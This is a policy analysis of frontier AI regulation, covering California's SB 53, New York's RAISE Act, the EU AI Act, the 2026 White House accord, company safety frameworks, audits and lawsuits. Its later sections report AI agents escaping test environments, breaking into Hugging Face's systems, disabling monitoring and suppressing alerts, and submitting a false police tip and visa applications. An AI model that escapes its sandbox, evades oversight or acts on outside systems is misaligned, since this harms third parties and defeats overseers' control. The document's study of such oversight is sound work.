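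The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if someone is hurt as a result. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts if this happens outside a test and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. So a company whose model broke into another firm's computers, without injuring anyone or causing enormous damage, could argue that it owed California no report. Several companies disclosed break-ins of roughly this kind in 2026.

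### New York, Illinois and Europe

Newsom's signing statement presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's legislature had already passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Before Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, she got lawmakers to agree to changes that brought it close to California's law. The changes removed the release ban and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

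New York kept two stricter features. Companies must report an incident within 72 hours, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the agency that fined Coinbase, will oversee them. The department has examiners and long experience of checking companies' programmes from the inside, which California's emergency office lacks. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Marta Ziosi, Scott Singer and their co-writers at the Carnegie Endowment, reports that Illinois has also followed California with a similar framework.

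The European Union legislated first, with its AI Act of 2024. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries "systemic risk", and its developer must assess and reduce that risk. A code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how to do this. Independent experts drafted it with comments from about a thousand participants. The companies that build the models also met separately with the drafters, which annoyed campaign groups. The code covers mostly the same subjects as SB 53, but it calls for outside evaluation in most cases and sets a deadline as short as two days for reporting the worst incidents.

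Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act binds every company it covers, so a company that refuses to sign has to show that it complies in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion of revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million.

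### SB 53 against the companies' own frameworks

SB 53 lists ten topics that a framework must address. The comparison below checks that list against the frameworks Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had in September 2025, when Newsom signed the law.

| What SB 53 requires a framework to cover | What the three companies already had |
|---|---|
| National and international standards and industry best practice | Little, though Google's security levels drew on a scale from the research institute RAND |
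| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | The core of all three |
| Measures to reduce the risk when a model reaches a threshold | In all three |
| Review of those measures before release or extensive internal use | In all three for release, uneven for internal use |
| Outside assessment | Mostly at the company's discretion; Anthropic promised a roughly yearly outside review of whether it had followed its procedures |
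| Updating the framework | In all three |
| Protecting unreleased weights | In all three |
| Responding to critical safety incidents | Thin; Anthropic promised emergency procedures and drills |
| Internal governance | In all three, such as a named officer at Anthropic and an advisory group at OpenAI |
| Risk from the company's own use of its models | Recent and partial; Google extended its framework to large-scale internal use a week before Newsom signed |

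Five of the ten were standard practice at all three companies, one was partly in place, and four were minimal or new. Some of the Californian statute's wording is also older, such as "unreleased model weights", which appears in the White House promises of 2023. Developers can comply with the law by putting the required information in a "system card", the report many companies already publish with a new model.

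In its findings, the legislature called publishing frameworks an "industry best practice" that the major developers had established voluntarily, but added that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The companies shaped this part of the law mostly by example, much as employers' grievance procedures shaped discrimination law. The bill may also have influenced the companies, which were already aware of it when they revised their frameworks in 2025.

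SB 53's main addition is to make a company's framework legally binding, where before 2026 it was only a promise. But the law requires each company only to describe "how" it approaches the ten matters and leaves the answers to the company, so a developer that sets its danger thresholds very high can comply as fully as one that sets them low. The penalty for breaking its own framework also gives a company a reason to promise less in it, and the law lets the company weaken its framework if it publishes a justification.

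SB 53 is weaker on deployment than the voluntary commitments the companies had made at Seoul. They had agreed not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, but the statute only requires them to review their risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy.

### What the bill lost on the way

Earlier versions of SB 53 were stricter. One would have required every large developer, from January 2030, to hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own safety protocol. The auditor would have sent the attorney general a summary. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that legislators deleted the audit before passage. They also replaced a duty to describe testing procedures "in specific detail" with a looser duty to describe an approach. They removed a provision letting the attorney general update the definition of covered models,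 and gave the Department of Technology the job of recommending changes to the legislature.

Not all the amendments favoured the companies. Legislators added the regular summaries about internal use, which matter because a company may run a powerful model in its own laboratory for months before selling it.

The public versions don't show who asked for each change, but OpenAI made one request publicly. In August 2025 it wrote to Newsom proposing that California treat a company as compliant if it had signed the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law partly adopts this approach. It lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as California's, which companies can then follow instead. The law also overrides any city or county rules on catastrophic risk adopted since the start of 2025, a protection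 that the drone makers had to win state by state.

Legislators had a reason to make SB 53 milder even without any lobbying, because Newsom had vetoed the stricter SB 1047. But the companies' opposition probably contributed to that veto, so their lobbying against SB 1047 may also have affected SB 53.

### The White House accord

The US federal government has no equivalent statute. On 29 September 2026, after several companies had disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems, President Trump and six executives signed a short document that he called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also titled the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Mark Zuckerberg signed for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Jensen Huang for the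 chipmaker Nvidia, and company president Greg Brockman for OpenAI.

Each company that trains or deploys frontier models agreed to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. They should also stop models from hacking outside systems.
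2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that someone fixes the faults.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to write new safety standards. The text, much of which appears in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), says that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". It sets no penalties or deadlines.

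Zuckerberg was the pledge's main author. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, reported that he began thinking about it at a state dinner for China's president the week before. According to Stan (2026), in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, the idea came out of a conversation there with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House. Zuckerberg talked to Huang and circulated a draft, and Huang gathered support among the guests at the White House lunch where the executives agreed to it. Politico's reporters confirmed the account with five people familiar with the meeting, two of whom said administration officials had also helped shape the text.

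Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch, but neither company signed the American pledge. Both companies had signed the European code, which a regulator oversees, so a general dislike of commitments does not explain why they didn't sign. Zuckerberg had refused the European code but drafted the American pledge.

The four layers closely resemble the arrangement the FTC imposed on Facebook in 2019, but they leave out the FTC's power to remove the assessor and the requirement that Zuckerberg personally certify compliance. The resemblance may be a coincidence, since banks have long organised their risk controls in similar layers, but these are the two parts a company would most want to leave out.

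Reactions divided over whether the accord was a first step or a substitute for law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei stressed it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, welcomed it as a path towards self-regulation that still left questions open. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Trump told reporters that it is very hard for an outsider to get inside such complex models. This is the old argument that only the firms know enough, made here on their behalf by the head of the government. Duball also quotes Alex Pascal, of Harvard's Berkman Klein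 Center, who called for legal liability and regulation instead.

The accord is stricter on outside audits than SB 53, which only requires a company to describe how it uses third parties. If a signatory writes the accord's audit into its framework, California's attorney general can penalise it for failing to carry out the audit. A company that wants the promise to remain purely moral will leave the audit out of its framework.

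### Policy staff, money and moves

The biotechnology company Cetus did its policy work through letters from its president, but the AI companies do much more. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic reported $280,000 and $720,000. These sums are small for companies of their size, and they leave out state lobbying, salaries for most policy work, and election spending, which is much larger. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political committee that favours light regulation and started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports stronger AI rules.

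OpenAI has concentrated on the states. *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (Curi, 2026) reports that the company hired three people for state policy in September 2026. Jessica Schumer, who had led Amazon's public policy work in New York and is the daughter of the Senate's Democratic leader, covers the Northeast. Caulder Harvill-Childs, a Republican who came from Meta, covers the Southeast, and Thomas MacLellan handles cyber defence. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's lobbying, calls the strategy "reverse federalism", in which a few large states adopt similar rules that become a national standard without Congress.

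Curi writes that OpenAI has "successfully influenced" the Californian and New York laws, but does not describe how. The New York bill is the better evidence of influence, because its penalties fell by 90% and its text moved closer to California's law, which OpenAI could already accept. This doesn't prove that OpenAI caused the changes, since Hochul may have had her own reasons to avoid a clash with California's rules.

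Companies have also hired people who wrote the government's policies. Dean Ball, a main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, joined OpenAI in July 2026 to lead a new team called Strategic Futures, according to *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (Dina, 2026). The team studies the risks of frontier AI, its effects on jobs and the relations between laboratories and governments. In August Anthropic made Cuéllar, co-lead of the California Report, its first chief global affairs officer. He reports to the company's president, Daniela Amodei, and manages its relations with the American government, according to *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* (Constantin, 2026).

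Some of the same people worked on *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report of November 2026 on how California should implement SB 53. Ziosi and colleagues discuss which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how the state should sort incident reports. Singer, the lead writer, had also been a lead writer of the California Report. Cuéllar was another of the writers and Ball was an adviser. According to the report's notes, both finished their work on it before Cuéllar moved to Anthropic and Ball to OpenAI. Another writer, Michael Chen, has moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Two other writers have gone to Coefficient Giving, a foundation that funds work on AI safety.

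These few people are advising on a law that grew out of their own earlier advice. Young regulators need moves like Chen's, which puts someone who understands the subject where the reports arrive. Cuéllar's move raises a fair question about timing, though he left for Anthropic ten months after Newsom signed SB 53 and had co-led the 2025 report with two academics. Nobody has produced evidence that the prospect of a company job affected the advice.

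### Scarce expertise or capture

Researchers worried about industry influence before any American state had a frontier AI law. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts most feared no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting as a way companies gained influence, thirteen mentioned advocacy and ten mentioned the industry's hold on academic research. The study did not measure whether the companies had changed any particular rule, and it now serves mainly as a record of what experts believed and expected.

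Something like each of the three outcomes has since appeared. Congress has passed no comprehensive law, California's penalties are low, and SB 53 covers catastrophes but not more common harms such as discrimination. But California and New York have adopted binding rules, which the experts might have expected companies to prevent. Most of what has been published since 2024 is reporting on particular cases, such as Gold's on the accord and Curi's on OpenAI. It is more concrete than the interviews, but it relies heavily on unnamed people and on what companies choose to tell reporters.

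There is a strong case that legislators relied on the companies because the expertise was there. Few people outside the companies had tested frontier models closely when legislators began writing, and early rules by outsiders can go badly wrong. For example, scientists who had hardly thought about factories set the 10-litre limit on spliced bacteria. Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may lock in bad rules and those that wait leave people exposed. SB 53 is a reasonable response. The state made practices that companies had shown to be workable enforceable, and it now collects incident reports and risk summaries that can support better rules. Advocacy groups sponsored the bill, and small developers escape most of the cost, so it does little to protect large developers from competition.

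There is also a serious case that this was regulatory capture. The companies choose the thresholds for what counts as dangerous, and legislators removed the outside audit that would have tested whether a company followed its own protocol. A stricter New York bill gave way to California's model, which OpenAI wants other large states to copy, and that could make a first experiment the upper limit on regulation. In Washington, executives of the regulated companies wrote the only national commitment, and the president who signed it opposes federal legislation. On this reading, companies got their way by offering governments a ready-made approach when governments felt they had to act.

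For SB 53, the expertise reading fits the public evidence better. The comparison of frameworks shows that the law closely follows the companies' practice, but that alone does not establish capture, and the legislature added duties that the companies had mostly not taken on. Proof that companies had asked for the audit's removal would shift this judgement towards weak capture. The accord fits the capture reading better, though it is a pledge and not yet a rule. Its effect depends on whether Congress later treats it as a minimum to build on or as a reason to do nothing.

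By January 2027 the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions in California's law of a frontier model and of the developers it covers. The department took comments until June 2026 and told commenters that it might publish their submissions with their names. If it does, outsiders will be able to compare what each company asked for with what the state recommends, which they could not do for the audit provision that was removed from the bill.

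## How frontier AI companies organise safety, compliance and audit

SB 53 requires large AI developers to describe their internal governance, but each company decides which teams to have, whom they report to and whether outsiders check their work. The leading companies had safety researchers years before the law and have mostly built their arrangements around them. How much this protects the public depends on whether those researchers can stop a release or only advise against it.

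### Who can stop a release

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, the chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company has assessed a model's risks adequately and may go ahead with training or release. Before they decide, the company's experts draft a risk report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the board, normally see the report after the two officials have approved it.

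The one exception is that the board and the Trust must both approve the report if a major part of Anthropic's argument for going ahead is that a dangerous model adds little risk because competitors' models are already as dangerous.

| Who | Main powers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Internal experts | Assess risks and draft a report every three to six months | They advise |
| Responsible Scaling Officer | Approves releases with the chief executive, reviews major contracts, interprets the policy | Shares the final decision |
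| Board | Approves changes to the policy, gets quarterly updates on possible breaches | Usually learns of a decision afterwards |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Can demand an outside review and must approve the choice of reviewer | Usually learns of a decision afterwards |
| Outside reviewer | Reads a nearly complete report and publishes comments | Cannot block a release |

The officer also proposes changes to the policy and receives reports of breaches. These are a lot of duties for one person, and Anthropic has added some safeguards. Staff can report a breach anonymously or to an executive who does not answer to the officer, and a complaint about the officer can go to a board member. At least 200 employees must get the full risk report, so many people inside the company could challenge a misleading public version.

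The governance rules in Anthropic's policy do not specify whom the officer reports to, who can dismiss them or how many staff they need. Facebook's 2019 order did specify who could dismiss its privacy compliance officers. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, its co-founder and chief science officer. Colleagues would find it hard to ignore a co-founder, but a chief science officer also has a stake in the models that the policy might hold back.

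*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public, concludes that the founders will largely run the company through a special share, and that they and the employees together can overrule the Trust. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not a safety body. If he is right, outsiders should give more weight to the Trust's specific power over outside reviewers than to its general role as guardian of the company's mission.

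Anthropic's legal and policy staff are outside this chain. Law360's *Anthropic Appoints New General Counsel* reports that the previous general counsel moved to a post coordinating with foreign governments. That move and Cuéllar's appointment as chief global affairs officer suggest that dealing with governments is now a separate job from giving legal advice.

OpenAI gives its board more power on paper. Under its Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the evidence and recommends a decision. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and the board can reverse the decision. A board committee on safety and security, chaired by Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, oversees the process. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with state attorneys general that this committee could halt a release even if the company's own thresholds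 allowed it.

Teams below the board have had less protection. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, complained publicly that safety had come second to products.

Under Google DeepMind's framework of early 2025, a model that reached a danger threshold went to internal councils, including one on responsibility and safety and another on artificial general intelligence. Under Meta's framework from the same month, senior leaders made the decision. Meta has experience the others may lack, because it has run its privacy programme under a stricter FTC order since 2020. That order does not cover catastrophic risk, but Meta could use the same structure for it.

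Staff numbers are the hardest part to judge. Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's framework sets a minimum number of people to do the assessments. Coinbase had the right department but too few people in it, which shows that reporting lines can look sound while work piles up.

### Why Anthropic keeps two documents

On 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) explains that the new framework would serve SB 53 and other regulatory requirements, while the older policy would remain voluntary and could go beyond the law or differ from it.

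Anthropic keeps its SB 53 compliance framework separate from its voluntary policy partly because the two define catastrophic risk differently. SB 53 sets numerical thresholds, such as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The voluntary policy reserves the term for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. An attack that killed 60 people would meet the law's threshold but might not count as catastrophic under the voluntary policy. Anthropic also wanted the voluntary policy to focus on its most important measures rather than list every legal duty.

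Another reason is legal. California can penalise a large developer for breaking its own statutory framework, and the developer must publicly justify material changes to it. A document without those consequences is easier to revise, and Anthropic has revised its voluntary policy often, issuing four versions between September 2023 and May 2025 and five between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

The February version made the largest change. Anthropic had previously committed to reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. The new version separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the recommendations if other developers don't. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

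The change was awkward because it came two months after the compliance framework was published. Anthropic had welcomed SB 53 because the law would ensure that commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later" as competition intensified. The company was open about the February change and gave its reasons. But the change shows that, while California can enforce the statutory framework, a company can still withdraw a voluntary promise as soon as it becomes burdensome.

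Having two documents makes it clearer which promises are enforceable, and a company may be more willing to try an ambitious measure if failing at it is not a legal violation. But most readers will probably judge a company by the more ambitious document. Lawyers might also disagree about how much legal freedom the voluntary document gives a company. SB 53 bars materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and consumer law bars deception generally, so a company that describes a practice in its voluntary policy and doesn't follow it could still be liable.

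Every large developer covered by SB 53 has the same reasons to split its documents, so outsiders comparing companies should first check which document a claim comes from.

### The December deadlines

The White House accord of September 2026 had no dates. On 3 December the federal AI task force, which the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force, met the six signatories and agreed some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

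| What each company agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Publish a dated plan for building technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt a minimum internal standard for the controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members meet and check that it is keeping to the accord | End of January 2027 |

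The signatories are Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The controls are supposed to monitor whether models behave as intended, including whether they "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps in some form, or had promised to. Anthropic's policy, for example, provides for a roughly yearly outside review of whether the company followed its own procedures. The accord's dates are therefore better evidence that the six had no common minimum than that none of them had a monitoring team or an auditor before December. A company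 that had long had an auditor could agree to the same deadline as one that had never looked for one.

Each company's deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before its deadline for having minimum standards, so the auditor may start with nothing to measure the company against. If the auditor helped to write the standards, it would then be checking its own work. Europe's Digital Services Act guards against this by limiting auditors' earlier consulting work.

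As Stan points out, the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies only "aim" to hold the board meeting. None of the five commitments requires a company to publish its auditor's findings or covers who may dismiss the auditor. Facebook's first order was weak on the same two points.

There may also be too few auditors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that one developer's proposals for regulation would need private assessors to build an industry from scratch. Anthropic wants its outside reviewers to have tested models for dangerous abilities, have no financial interest in the company and not depend entirely on AI companies for their income. But Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that no well-established organisations do this kind of review. Six companies now need an auditor in the same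 month, and those that wait longest will probably have the least choice.

### The first legal tests

Government lawyers acted before the auditors did. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident.

California attorney general Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards and misled the public about its safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He calls the company a "public nuisance" under state law and wants a judge to order it to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Bonta investigated OpenAI after the break-in and now describes the attack as "entirely foreseeable"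 (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. He said that since the break-in, OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions. He also promised to keep working with the attorney general's office.

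The reply is partly fair, because Anthropic has disclosed similar incidents. It does not answer the claim that OpenAI's public statements were deceptive, which depends on what the company knew when it made them. Bonta's complaint draws much of its evidence from OpenAI's own disclosures, including an October report that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. Other companies may conclude that disclosing such problems is dangerous. A court could reduce that risk by treating prompt disclosure as a point in the company's favour.

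An intrusion that hurts nobody may not count as a reportable incident under SB 53. Claims of public nuisance or deception don't depend on SB 53's definitions, and an order to surrender profits could cost a company much more than SB 53's penalties. But nuisance claims are uncertain, and a judge may doubt that a law made for problems such as polluted water and blocked roads suits an AI laboratory.

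The FTC has also returned to the subject, with the same power over unfair and deceptive practices that it used against Facebook. In October, CBS News (2026), in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, said the agency had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design.

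The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December, Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg. Both companies had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. Some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption may cover such testing, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, 2026). If it does, the Commission would be investigating real-world harm from a test that was outside its legal reach.

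### How long companies took to notice and report

OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, within about three weeks of it happening, whereas Facebook's users waited more than two years to hear about Cambridge Analytica.

Anthropic was slower in a case that did less damage. In July, a model it was testing with internet access submitted a false tip to a police website in Philadelphia. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" (Fortune, 2026, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*). Anthropic described the impact of this and similar cases as minimal. It suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, a substantial step because it gives up a realistic way of testing.

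The federal task force's first action also followed an Anthropic test. A model had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force then told AI companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

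Reporting deadlines would have done little about the Philadelphia delay. California's 15-day limit starts only when the company discovers the incident, so a company that checks its logs once a quarter can take up to three months to find an incident and still report it on time. The regulator would learn more by asking both when the model acted and when somebody noticed. If the gap is long, the company needs better monitoring, however quickly it files the report.

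Companies can also forget to notify someone about an incident, as Coinbase seems to have done with its state regulator after the 2021 phishing thefts. An AI agent that acts on outside websites could affect a police force, a consulate and a private company in one week, and each would expect to hear about it. Keeping a list of contacts and naming someone to call them would cost almost nothing.

### Real or symbolic compliance

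The best sign of real compliance is a product that staff delayed or stopped. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and chief executive Sam Altman said the next day that the company was pacing its progress, which sometimes meant not training a model. The halt counts in OpenAI's favour, but the report by Rugaber and colleagues does not identify who made the decision, and the halt came one day before the White House meeting. The evidence would be stronger if the Safety Advisory Group or the board committee had stopped a release that Altman wanted.

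Anthropic has been unusually willing to list its own lapses. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under the voluntary policy and reported several, which its log of changes still includes (Anthropic, 2026). It had completed one set of evaluations three days late, left out some basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do, and designed some tests without the safety margin the policy required.

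Anthropic's remedy is less reassuring. It extended the policy's interval between evaluations from three months to six, arguing that rushing makes tests worse. The argument is reasonable, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it was the real reason. A company that writes its own rules can always fix a breach by relaxing the rule, so a sceptic would want to see whether the company ever tightens a rule after breaking it.

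Anthropic has published some unflattering facts in its risk assessments that only it could know. In February 2026 it concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. Temu's generic risk assessment contained nothing comparable.

The yearly outside review of Anthropic's procedures gives weaker evidence because it is designed to cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that the right people signed a risk report without judging whether they should have signed it. Auditors of social media platforms in Europe also tended to check procedures rather than outcomes. Anthropic's other kind of outside review covers substance, including the quality of the reasoning, but it is required only when the Trust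 asks for it, or when a risk report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information.

*AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) cites a series of prominent resignations over safety at the leading companies, and reports that OpenAI cut the time it spent testing models before release. The resignations are ambiguous evidence about internal oversight, because staff who leave in protest were independent enough to object, but their departure leaves the company with fewer people likely to object next time.

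In remarks reproduced in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier*, Representative Lori Trahan said that no independent auditors verify the companies' safety claims, and called for compulsory audits and stronger protection for whistleblowers. Her first point is slightly too strong, since voluntary reviews do take place, but no American law yet requires the kind of audit she wants.

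### An industry body under government supervision

After AI companies agreed to a voluntary accord on AI standards, President Trump said they were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The accord gives them few means of doing so, since a signatory that breaks its promise faces no penalty from the others. Thomas, a Harvard law student who has worked at the White House budget office, had proposed a stronger version in April.

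His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American stockbrokers. Every brokerage firm must join, and FINRA writes rules, inspects its more than 3,000 members, and can fine a firm or bar it from the business. Members' fees pay for its budget of about $1.3 billion a year. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, can reverse FINRA's decisions and must approve its rules, except that minor rule changes take effect at once and the SEC has 60 days to undo them.

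For AI, Thomas proposes that Congress create a new supervising agency and require every company above a certain size to join the industry body. Thomas would build that body from the Frontier Model Forum, an association that included every major frontier company except xAI in April 2026. Each member would have a board seat alongside independent directors, and companies could lend safety staff to the committees that write audit rules. If a model scored above a danger threshold, its developer would have to pass further tests before release, and the body could suspend a model released without them.

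His main argument is that competition gives each company a reason to cut corners, even if all would prefer not to, because a company that spends more on safety releases later and loses customers. A rule that binds every company removes that disadvantage. Rivals who privately agree on safety rules also risk breaking antitrust law, and a statute could protect them. Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its unilateral commitment in its February rewrite, which supports his argument about competition.

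The strongest objection is that the companies could capture the body. FINRA has thousands of members with conflicting interests, while an AI body would have perhaps a dozen, each rich and politically influential. Thomas acknowledges this risk and proposes strong independent directors, protection for whistleblowers and an agency willing to step in. He also thinks a small membership would be easier to watch. Both effects are plausible, but the safeguards rely on the supervising agency, which would start with almost none of the expertise. It would have to judge rules written by staff the companies had lent to the committees.

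Thomas worries less that large companies would write rules to keep out new ones, because training a frontier model already costs billions of dollars and compliance would add little to that. This argument holds for companies already at the frontier, but it is less convincing for a smaller developer close to the membership threshold, which could decide to stay below it.

The older cases support government supervision more than self-regulation. The nuclear operators' institute needed the federal regulator's help with its most stubborn member, and the chemical makers' early scheme, which had no outside checks, did not speed up cuts in pollution. The accord is more like the chemical scheme, and Thomas's proposal would add the government agency it lacks.

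The Institute for Security and Technology suggests a simpler alternative. Because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government assessments might be faster and more independent than those of a new private industry. They would avoid the conflict of interest that arises when companies pay their own auditors, but the government would need to hire people who can earn far more at the companies. California's SB 813 would instead have a state commission license private verifiers, whose approval would give companies some protection from lawsuits. Joining would be voluntary, so the companies with the weakest safety work could stay out.

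Government assessors look like the best of these options for the next few years, because they need the fewest new institutions and there are few companies to examine. An industry body becomes more useful when there are more developers than a small agency can visit. Both options need Congress to act, or at least to provide funding, and so far it has done neither for this purpose.

### What is new about AI companies

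BitInstant had a compliance officer in name only and nobody looking for harm, whereas the leading AI companies had people looking for harm before they were regulated. Anthropic published its first scaling policy more than two years before SB 53 took effect, so by then it already had thresholds, tests and a responsible officer. This made the first rules easier to write and to meet.

It also left a weakness that biotechnology companies would recognise. Safety researchers are good at finding out what a model can do, but less used to proving that they tested it on time and as the policy required. Anthropic concluded in its first-year review that it needed a better process for tracking its compliance. Ronald Wiegand of Abbott made a similar point about written records in 1977.

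Expertise is also more concentrated than it was in most of the older industries. University scientists understood gene splicing at least as well as the companies did, and NIH could fill its advisory committee with them. Thomas notes that much of what a regulator needs to know about frontier models is proprietary or practical knowledge that only insiders have. Academics can't repeat a company's tests on an unreleased model without access to it. The few people who could check a company's work have often worked at one of its rivals, and Anthropic's rules on conflicts of interest show how hard it is to find someone both qualified and independent.

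The third difference, which has no precedent, is that AI models can do part of the compliance work themselves. A capable model could probably get through a backlog of alerts like Coinbase's much faster than the contractors did, and a company could run the model every night. Anthropic plans to keep logs of all its critical development work and use AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by staff or models, and training that departs from its published principles.

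A model used for compliance checks may have the fault it is checking for. OpenAI reported that its agents were able to switch off monitoring. In its policy, Anthropic anticipates a time when AI systems produce much of the evidence behind a risk assessment and could be manipulating it, and calls for very high standards of proof if that happens. It still helps for people to check a sample of the model's finished work, as auditors did with Coinbase's contractors, provided they choose the sample themselves and the model cannot tell which items they will pick.
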